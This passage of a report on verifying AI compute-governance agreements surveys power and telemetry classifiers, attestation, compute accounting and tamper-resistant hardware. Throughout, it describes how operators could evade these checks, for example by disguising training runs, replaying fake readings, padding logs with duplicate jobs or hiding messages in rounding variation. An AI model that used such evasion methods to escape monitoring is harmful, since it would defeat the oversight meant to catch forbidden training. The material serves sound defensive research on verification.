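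The test is also easier for nerve agents because the world needs so little of them. The one-tonne ceiling is less than a thousandth of what Syria declared, so a state can't hide an arsenal inside its permitted stock. Inference, by contrast, accounts for about half of a leading developer's computing, and a data centre that does nothing else may have enough chips for a forbidden run. Such a data centre is more like a Schedule 3 plant, which makes chemicals in huge civilian demand, than like Porton Down. The treaty allows only one-day inspections of Schedule 3 plants, with five days' notice. Diplomats who cite the Convention as a model for AI should specify which of its inspection rules they mean.

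Material balance applies only partly to computation. Inspectors can use compute accounting to check that an operator's chip-hours add up, but they cannot remeasure a past computation the way they can reweigh a stock of sarin. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so the theft creates no shortfall like the one left by stolen sarin.

The treaty's timetable would also be far too slow. Two years between visits may be reasonable for a small laboratory, but a large data centre could finish a forbidden run in about a month. The five days before a challenge inspection are long enough for an operator to delete saved models and edit logs, which are the nearest thing a data centre has to chemical residue. Watching the exits wouldn't help much either, because the treaty lets inspectors check trucks leaving the site but not people or their private cars. A model with 500 billion parameters,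 stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive that someone could carry out in a pocket. The operator could also send it out over the network.

Managed access also needs rethinking for data centres, where inspectors need to examine the computers themselves and the operator may consider its code, its model and its customers' data to be its most valuable secrets. At a chemical plant, by contrast, staff can log off the computers and cover the screens without hiding much that inspectors need to see.

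The rules for converted weapons factories may be a better starting point for a data centre that used to train large models and whose operator says it now only runs them. Its staff would still know how to train models, and the fast links between its chips might still be in place. Ten years of access at any time would be a lot to ask of a commercial operator, and ten years is a long time in AI. But a treaty could reasonably impose stricter checks on such a site than on one whose hardware was never suitable for a large training run.

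## Experiments that detect training from chip readings and power draw

A verifier can measure a computation only while it is running. A working chip draws current, gets hot, fills its memory and exchanges data with the machines around it. In 2026 several research groups tested whether they could use these signs to distinguish training from inference. They used GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, and mostly tested one at a time.

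### Why training leaves a physical trace

Inference consists only of the prediction step, or forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, and then updates the parameters.

The update is brief, but it may be the easiest part of training to recognise. It does little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of data, so the chip spends much of the time waiting for its memory and draws less current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU and found that the update distinguished training more clearly than anything else did.

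Training on a large cluster should also produce a slower cycle in power draw. The chips compute together at high power, then draw perhaps 30 per cent less while they exchange their corrections over the interconnect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second. Inference should have no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

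Training takes three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same amount of text, and no disguise can remove that difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that energy use therefore also reveals training. But a verifier reading a power meter doesn't know how much text the chip has processed, and inference on three times as much text takes about the same amount of arithmetic as training. Rahman and Tajdari also examined 286 set-ups on an H100 that involved no training, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic similar to that of training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

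### Nine readings from inside the chip

Standard management software reports the condition of Nvidia's GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, taken once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting the readings doesn't measurably slow the chip, and they reveal no code, training data or parameters.

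The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

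They then built a classifier, a program that sorts readings into "training" and "not training". The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the data. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell.

On runs it had not been trained on, the classifier classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. These figures cover the whole collection, including disguised runs. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

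The classifier also stayed above 99 per cent accurate when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the data. But a classifier built from data on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. A verifier would need readings from a good range of hardware, though perhaps not from the exact model being checked.

### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and then the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once its training data included examples of a disguise, the classifier recognised that disguise every time. A real operator might use a disguise that the verifier has no examples of, so they also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of the training data.

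| Disguises left out of the classifier's data | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average of 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Hardest family | 43% |
| Families that spread training over several GPUs | 99.6% or more |

Gargiulo and Kulp's later paper gives the average for left-out disguises as 98.2 per cent, but that is the accuracy on the whole collection.

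The averages overstate the classifier's performance in one respect, because an evader would choose the disguise that is hardest to detect. The test also assumes that the verifier already has examples of similar disguises. Two of the families came from the last round, in which the evader knew exactly how the previous classifier worked. These disguises fooled that classifier up to 94 per cent of the time before it had any examples of this kind. A regulator that publishes its classifier should expect a similar rate of evasion, at least until it collects new examples.

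The result for several GPUs is the most encouraging because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Chips that share a job must exchange data, which leaves additional traces in the readings.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory, and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

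They recorded 930 ordinary traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even when the model being run was not in the data it had learned from. Labelling every trace as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 38,000 measurements a second, so the faster sampling was unnecessary.

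They then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. When tested on each disguise without having seen examples of it, the classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current during the update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

Gargiulo and Kulp wrote that rule after studying the disguise it defeats, so its success is little evidence that they could detect a new one. They also set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they repeated this with some recordings held back, the rule caused a few false alarms.

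In the models they timed, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If the same were true of a large cluster, the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take 40 to 94 days.

A chatbot first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates an answer, which mostly keeps the chip's memory busy. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces cover only the first stage. Their 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how well the method would work in an exempt data centre, where a chip may spend much of its day generating answers.

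### Checking for the declared work instead

The newest experiment checks a chip's activity against what its operator declares. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 while it processed prompts, generated answers and sat idle, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector flags any current that looks different from the recordings, so it needs no examples of training, disguised or not.

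The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a day's recordings, with 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among declared inference. It caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

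This approach checks whether the chips are still doing the declared job, so it suits a use-based exemption, such as the American one for recommenders, better than a training detector does. However, an alarm shows only that something undeclared is running. When Kimpson ran harmless non-AI work on the chip, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time.

The verifier also has to get the original recordings right. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the detector flagged all prompt reading. Such false alarms would be a nuisance, but the verifier would notice them. With other faults in the recordings, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on the declared work either. Kimpson writes that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". A verifier would have to supervise the recording to ensure no training was happening, and later run some training to test the alarm.

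One recording session is not enough to build a reliable detector. In a rough check, detectors based on a few minutes of answer-writing from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Kimpson's operator also declared only one small model, with 168 million parameters. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models and replace them often. Each model would need its own recordings, and nobody has measured how much work that would take.

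Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings. The one built with examples of disguises flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed all of one disguised run. The equipment and the models were different, so this wasn't a fair test. But a verifier who took a classifier from a laboratory to somebody else's data centre would face the same kind of mismatch, and she couldn't tell from the classifier which way it would fail.

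### One meter for a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip is a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied what a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect. Their method searches five minutes of readings at a time for the regular repeating pattern of a training run and tracks the pattern if it speeds up or slows down. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

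These results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to make their own assumptions about inference and have not checked those assumptions against a real site. They also can't test the idea on one GPU, because the beat comes mainly from many chips stopping to exchange data.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, is much less optimistic about power. It estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which the electricity company can see but which looks like many other industrial loads, and concludes that there is no distinctive signature at this scale. That is probably right for ordinary electricity meters, which record a total every 15 minutes or every hour. But if the simulation is realistic, the survey is too pessimistic about a fast meter at a site the verifier already knows about.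 Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem, which Parshall (2026) tries to solve with grid data in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

A steady beat doesn't prove that the chips are training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference and a GPU's own power controls can also produce one. An operator may also be allowed some fine-tuning, which has a beat too. Some data centres may install equipment to smooth their power draw for the sake of the grid, which could hide the beat from a meter outside. The verifier would then need another meter between that equipment and the chips.

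### False alarms at 10,000 GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs running only inference, and the classifier classified each one every 30 seconds, it would make 28.8 million classifications a day. About 880,000 of them would be false flags, too many for any inspectorate to investigate one by one.

Real training would be hard to pick out among the false flags. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were training all day, they would add about 285,000 correct flags to some 872,000 false ones, so about three in four flags would still be wrong.

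The verifier has to pool the results over time, which can make a classifier very good over a day even if it looks poor on a single window. If the errors fall at random, each GPU that does no training gets about 88 false flags a day, and hardly any of the 10,000 would ever reach 140 in a day. A GPU that trained for one hour would get about 200. Even the hardest disguise, detected 43 per cent of the time, would produce more than 1,200 flags if it ran all day.

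All of this assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A classifier makes mistakes because some kinds of inference resemble training, and a chip may do the same kind of inference for weeks. The same 880,000 flags could come from 306 GPUs that aren't training but that the classifier flags in every window. Watching them for longer wouldn't help, because the false flags would keep accumulating. The classifier that flagged all of Kimpson's prompt reading made this sort of error.

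Pooling over chips has the same weakness. A big training run should trigger flags on thousands of GPUs at once, which random errors would almost never do. But a popular chatbot also runs the same model on thousands of GPUs, so if the classifier is wrong about one of them, it may be wrong about them all. Someone would then have to find out what the flagged chips were doing, which would take more than power readings. There might be only a few such jobs to examine, though, which is far more manageable than 880,000 flags.

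Kimpson and colleagues tested pooling in their simulation of a whole site. They gave each five-minute window a score that averages no more than 1 when there is no training, multiplied the scores together as the day went on, and raised an alarm if the product passed 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of accusing an innocent site below one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the method raised three false alarms.

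They tried the pooled test on the best disguise they had found, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of single windows. The test caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Most of the remaining 13 per cent would probably never have been caught, because their scores did not grow on average. In a small experiment, training with this disguise also took 93 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model, which would lengthen the 29-day run to 56 days.

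The guarantee assumes that the windows are independent when there is no training. That held in the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues accept that a real site could have a persistent background load that causes false alarms for weeks. A verifier would have to set the threshold using readings taken at the site when she was sure nobody was training there.

Kimpson's single-GPU detector has a lower false-alarm rate, but one alarm in 8.8 hours still becomes about 27,000 a day across 10,000 GPUs. The chip was also idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour generating answers. The detector raised no false alarms while the chip was generating answers, but that period is too short to establish a rate, and the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

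### From eight GPUs to a data centre

No one has published a test of these methods on a frontier training run, or even on a medium-sized cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. The two experiments with current probes used one GPU each.

Larger clusters may well be easier to monitor, as Rahman and Tajdari expect, because a big run involves so much communication between chips. But machines in different racks communicate over different equipment from chips in the same machine, and the traces could also differ.

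The inference in these experiments is also simpler than inference in practice. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the kinds of work they didn't test, and that is the main job of a chatbot's data centre. There, the load rises and falls with demand, and several models may share the machines. The false-alarm rate there could be higher or lower than 3.06 per cent, and a regulator would have to measure it before relying on the method.

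All of the hardware came from Nvidia, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs or Chinese accelerators. The disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment relied on standard AI software, and a developer with its own low-level code might find better ones.

Even a perfect detector would miss some of the borderline work described earlier, such as writing attempts for a reinforcement learning run somewhere else.

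### How much computation a power meter could miss

Recognising the type of work is easier than measuring the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra computation an operator could hide on A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, without making the energy total look suspicious. They assumed that the verifier has a perfect meter and knows that the declared work ran.

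An energy meter can miss a great deal of hidden work. The energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold in the researchers' measurements, depending on the number format and the data, so the same total energy can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, the meter readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is an upper limit, and real schedules may not reach it. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, though it was simple low-precision arithmetic rather than a training run.

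Extra checks could lower the upper limit to 0.059. The verifier would have to rerun the declared work on her own hardware, know how fast the operator's chip was running, and be able to assume a lot about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for establishing the chip's speed is ready for use.

Even 0.059 would be too much at a large site. If that figure held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden capacity could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about six and a half months. A power meter therefore can't account for compute by itself. It is more useful for detecting the pattern of training, which gives the verifier a reason to look at the operator's records.

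### Whether the verifier can believe the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the nine readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company is checking a customer, who doesn't control the software that collects the readings. But if the operator is under suspicion and controls the machine, it could send invented readings or replay old ones recorded during real inference, and a better classifier wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need hardware that protects and signs the readings.

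An independent meter can catch some deception. For 49 of the workloads, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. On ordinary work, the two rose and fell together almost watt for watt. Several of the disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, so that it drew 180 to 230 watts, not counting the GPU, instead of the usual 68 to 80. Only the plug's readings included this extra power. The test used a desktop computer with one GPU, and the difference might be harder to see in a building full of servers.

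The verifier's own probe avoids the problem of invented readings, but somebody has to install it and protect it from interference. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require the regulator to monitor the site continuously. In the experiments, each GPU had its own probe, so a site with 10,000 GPUs might need 10,000 probes. Kimpson didn't test whether one probe could cover several chips. A meter for the whole site would be much simpler to install and guard, but the evidence for it so far comes from a simulation.

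*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for cases where the verifier trusts neither the computer nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles that take a known time to solve and times the answers. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answers come late. In tests on Nvidia's T4 and H100 chips, running a language model at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

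One of the tests by Monfared and colleagues checks memory instead of speed. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later asks, at an unpredictable moment, for a calculation that uses all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, some of the data no longer fitted, and the delay revealed this.

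These tests show whether a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues give no rates for false alarms or missed detections. The tests are also awkward to use on a chip that is doing permitted work, because constant puzzles slow down inference and the memory test takes up most of the space the model needs. The tests would be more useful for spare chips that the operator says are idle. If a data centre declares that 2,000 of its 10,000 GPUs are held in reserve for busy hours, a verifier could use random puzzles to check that claim without trusting any reading the operator supplies.

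## Designs for attesting to how chips were used

A verifier who wants to find out what 10,000 chips did last month needs a record of their work and a reason to believe the operator didn't make it up afterwards. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity, its software or the work it did, could supply both.

### How a chip signs a statement

The manufacturer first puts a secret key into the chip at the factory and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the secret key, but not to forge a signature.

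Each time the chip starts up, a small program fixed into the hardware computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. Each piece of software then does the same for the next until the whole system is running. In a stricter version called secure boot, the chip refuses to run any system software that lacks an approved signature.

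To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with its list of hashes. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and the hashes against a list of approved software. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. Nvidia's H100 already has the main parts of such a system, including keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

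A valid signature proves that a device holding the secret key signed this report. If the key is still secret and the start-up program is sound, it also proves that the chip started with the listed software. It doesn't prove that the software is free of security holes or that the operator has no other chips. It also doesn't show which jobs the chip ran after starting, unless the approved software recorded them. In the chatbot data centre described at the start, all 1,000 chips could pass this test and later train a new model, because the same system software can run both jobs. Attesting to use therefore requires software that logs every job and that the operator can't edit or switch off.

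### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that keeps code and data hidden from others with access to the machine, including its administrators. It also attests to which program is running inside. Chip companies sell the technology as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to rent cloud computers without letting the cloud company read their data.

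A verifier could use a TEE to test a model she isn't allowed to see. The two sides first agree on a program. The operator then supplies its model in encrypted form, the verifier supplies her test, and the TEE releases only the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot tested models, which is a much smaller job than accounting for everything a data centre does.

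Large AI jobs run on many GPUs, and how well TEEs now cover such jobs is unclear. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU TEEs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. But that statement relies on an earlier paper, which said Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation of chips. That generation is now out, and Ansari's September taxonomy notes that Nvidia has documented confidential computing for the B200 as well as the H100. TEEs therefore probably now support jobs spread over GPUs in the same server. Attesting to a job on thousands of GPUs is much harder, and neither taxonomy describes anyone doing it.

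Security is a bigger worry, because the suspect at an exempt data centre may be the operator, who has the chips and can open them. Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from other customers and from the cloud company's software. The H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. Baker and colleagues describe how, in 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related hardware. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

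These weaknesses matter less if an attack works on only one chip at a time. A large training run needs thousands of chips, and Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to cut open and alter that many. Inspectors might also notice the damage. A flaw that affects every chip of a type is a more serious danger. It could be a software vulnerability or a back door added during design or manufacturing.

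### Compute accounting, step by step

Compute accounting needs records that a verifier can check. Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s exempted for inference, and a verifier wants to account for how they were used over the past 30 days.

First, she needs a register of the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of chip owners that starts at the factories, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The directory would follow each chip through resale and disposal. Baker and colleagues would confirm it by tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The register matters because an operator with 2,000 secret chips can pass all the later steps. But it is hard to register chips that are already in use, let alone the hundreds of thousands that smugglers may have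 taken into China.

Next, the verifier calculates the available time: 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 7.2 million chip-hours. Every chip counts towards the total until the operator shows that it was idle or broken.

The operator then logs what the chips did. For inference, the log includes the model, prompts, answers and settings. For any permitted training, it includes the data in the order used and copies of the model saved during training. The operator gives the verifier only hashes of these records. The verifier can't read the records from the hashes, but can detect later changes because an altered record would no longer match its hash.

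The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator puts the records for those hashes into a computer that both sides trust, which re-runs the work and compares the results. If they match, the verifier accepts those chip-hours as explained.

If the operator's declared work accounts for 92 per cent of the chip time and passes verification, 576,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, out of 7,200,000. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second per H100, as assumed earlier, those hours could be enough for a training run of about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit in the draft treaty. At the slightly lower efficiency used for the larger runs, the figure is 8.3 × 10^23, just under the limit.

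By the figures Shavit lists, the remainder would be enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, about three times. It would not be enough to train PaLM, Google's 2022 model, even if the chips ran at full speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight years if every month left the same remainder.

The table shows how long the same operator would need to reach 10^24 FLOP using only the unexplained time from each month.

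| Share of time explained | Unexplained chip-hours each month | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 576,000 | 29 days |
| 97% | 216,000 | 2½ months |
| 99% | 72,000 | 8 months |
| 99.9% | 7,200 | About 6 years |

To keep the total below 10^24 for a year, the operator would have to account for about 99.4 per cent of its time. A limit of 10^26 is much easier to verify at a site of this size.

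The verifier must also allow for false entries she didn't sample. The arithmetic is the same as for spot-checking serial numbers. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. After 300 clean checks, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the declared work is false, which in the example is up to 66,000 more chip-hours. After 3,000 clean checks, this limit falls to about 6,600.

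The checks may not take much compute. If each one re-runs one chip-hour of inference, 3,000 checks would occupy about four H100s for a month. Checking training can take more, because even a short segment of a large run may have used thousands of chips together.

### Results that differ between runs

Re-running a job is a reliable test only if the job gives the same result each time, and on AI chips it often doesn't. Chips round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which the chip rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

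In a chatbot, the order can depend on how many requests a chip handles together. The differences are tiny, but one may change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then be completely different.

A verifier could accept results that are close enough to the originals. In the method that Shavit builds on, the verifier repeats a segment of training and checks that the resulting parameters are within a set distance of the saved ones. Baker and colleagues note that in some training experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. But any tolerance leaves some room to cheat, and a cheat could also hide messages in the permitted variation.

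Cankaya would instead remove the variation by having the operator record everything that affects the rounding: the chip model, the exact parameters, how the job was split between chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size, a single whole number, keeps changing during inference. Cankaya has used such information to reproduce the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly, though the software is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

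A mismatch would still not prove cheating, because a faulty chip, a bug in the verifier's software or a cosmic ray could also cause one. The two sides need to agree beforehand on how they will investigate mismatches, or the operator could blame every violation on a malfunction.

### Declared work that never happened

A matching re-run proves that the declared job produces the declared result. It doesn't prove that the operator spent the declared chip-hours on it.

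The operator in the example could do only half of the declared inference and enter every job twice. Each re-run would match, and the operator would have another 3.3 million chip-hours for a secret run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the log for duplicates and expecting operators to store common answers instead of computing them again. Some duplicates will be legitimate, since many people ask a chatbot the same question, so the verifier would have to decide how many to allow.

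An operator could also submit code full of useless calculations and never run them, or use a much smaller model to predict a large model's answers and claim that the large model produced them. To catch the second trick, the verifier could ask for some of the large model's intermediate results, which the small model wouldn't produce. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations harder to detect. An honest company may also run wasteful code, so the verifier has to judge both whether a job ran and how long it should have taken.

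### Snapshots of a chip's memory

Much of this work began with Shavit's proposal, which relies on the fact that a chip used for training holds part of the model in its memory. Software built into the chip would save a copy of that part at random moments, compute its hash, and store the hash where the operator can't change it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and collect the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a training history that leads to the saved parameters. A trusted cluster, cut off from outside networks, would re-run parts of that history.

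Shavit's calculations assume an average of only one snapshot per chip every ten days. By the formula in the paper, inspectors at the 10,000-chip site would have to examine about 60 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching a 30-day run of at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of around 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

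Snapshots suit an inference exemption well because those taken on different days should all match a model the operator has declared. Parameters that keep changing would suggest training.

An operator could invent a false history, for example by claiming that the saved parameters were just the random numbers from which training begins. Shavit proposes requiring operators to generate those numbers by a known method, so that inspectors can recognise them. Operators could also commit to their training data before they start, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training. Baker and colleagues describe another trick, in which "training" code replaces the parameters with finished ones hidden in the data. Researchers have defences against many such tricks but haven't proved that the defences are complete.

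Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from unrelated work such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore remain exempt from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only chips the operator had agreed to have monitored.

### Certificates for every job

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which would cover all of a chip's work instead of random moments. The chip would sign a statement linking each result to the model, code and data that produced it. Secure boot would prevent the operator from deleting a certificate or avoiding creating one. The set of certificates must be complete, because an operator could otherwise hide some work and provide genuine certificates for the rest.

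Because chip security may fail, Baker and colleagues include the certificates as one of six layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, which copy data travelling between chips or servers
- sensors that measure power and other physical signs, combined with re-running declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Each layer could in principle check compliance by itself, so the scheme could still work if one layer were flawed. The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could be introduced first, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small, loyal group.

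Network taps don't rely on the AI chips' own security, and a verifier could add them to existing data centres. But one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passes. The best places for a tap are the links between individual chips, but these are very fast and often proprietary. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from the samples that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared.

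### Receipts that prove a negative

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) puts a second processor between an AI chip and the outside world. This processor sits with the chip in a sealed case and wipes its secret keys if someone breaks in. Ansari describes a version by Petrie and colleagues in which the processor monitors the instructions and data going to and from the chip. It can then sign receipts for how much computation the chip did and which data it used.

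The receipts could help prove that a chip was not used in a particular way, by the same subtraction as in compute accounting. If receipts for inference cover 98 per cent of the work a chip could have done, at most 2 per cent could have gone to training. This works only if the operator can't count the same computation twice, so the processor keeps a running total and assigns each operation to one receipt. The operator can prove the claim without revealing its code or its customers' data.

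Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still described the wider FlexHEG framework as in an early design stage. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that strong physical security could take several years.

### Whether rivals need a computer they both trust

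Most of these designs need somewhere to re-run the operator's work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and building one shared data centre that both sides have verified. The shared centre would run the checks and protect each side's secrets. Like Scher and Thiergart, they worry about training spread across many sites, so the hardware would have to go into small data centres too. They judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

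Cankaya doubts that rival states can build a complex computer they both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

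In Cankaya's design, each side needs to trust only its own computer:

1. A tap computes hashes of all the data entering or leaving a group of AI chips.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre, and a splitter sends a copy of the same light to the operator. The operator can then check that the tap is sending only hashes.
3. The operator keeps the original data. When the verifier picks some hashes, it must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre.
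4. At least three computers in the room re-run the work and check it against the rules. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If everything is in order, it need contain only the hashes that they checked.

Both sides must still guard the building and inspect the parts that carry the light, but a glass splitter is much easier to examine than a processor. Even AI chips that nobody trusts can re-run the work. They receive the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so they can't pass the check by copying it.

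Taps at the edge of a group of chips don't show what happens inside it. Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips for inference. A group of 300 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 77 days without sending anything past the tap. The group would serve far fewer users during that time, and the operator would have to smuggle out the finished model. Cankaya therefore adds checks that compare each group's output with its capacity, timed tests of what is in its memory, and defences against hidden signals sent by radio or through power lines.

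Some of the parts exist, such as the 60 commercial devices that Frankfurt's stock exchange uses to tap and record its traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that produces the required hashes, and no one has built the special-purpose circuit needed to remove hidden messages from network traffic. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes.

For a domestic regulator, the disagreement over shared computers hardly matters, because it and the operator may be content to use the same commercial hardware. Between rival states, Cankaya's approach looks safer. A hidden flaw in a shared computer could mislead one side without warning, while three computers from different suppliers should produce different results if someone has tampered with one. The disadvantages are more equipment to guard and a dispute whenever a machine breaks down.

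| Design | What the operator reveals | What the verifier must trust | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory snapshots (Shavit) | Its chips and hashes of its training records; the records themselves only inside the trusted cluster | The chip's logging software and the cluster | Research methods for re-checking training, some of which other researchers have fooled |
| Workload certificates (Baker and colleagues) | Signed statements and test results | The AI chip, including its designer and factory | A limited open-source version |
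| FlexHEG receipts | The receipts needed for a claim | The added processor and its sealed case | Designs |
| Verification hardware and a shared data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Results of agreed checks | Hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified | A plan |
| Taps with separate computers (Cankaya) | Hashes and audit results | Its own computer, the optical parts and the guards | Commercial taps and software that exactly re-runs a small model |

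### Mathematical proof instead of a re-run

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the isolated room. It proves mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, and the verifier can check it without re-running the computation or seeing private inputs such as the model.

Such proofs are slow to produce. One GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 word fragments correctly. Ansari's September taxonomy rates the method as needing research because proving every answer from a leading model would take far too much computation.

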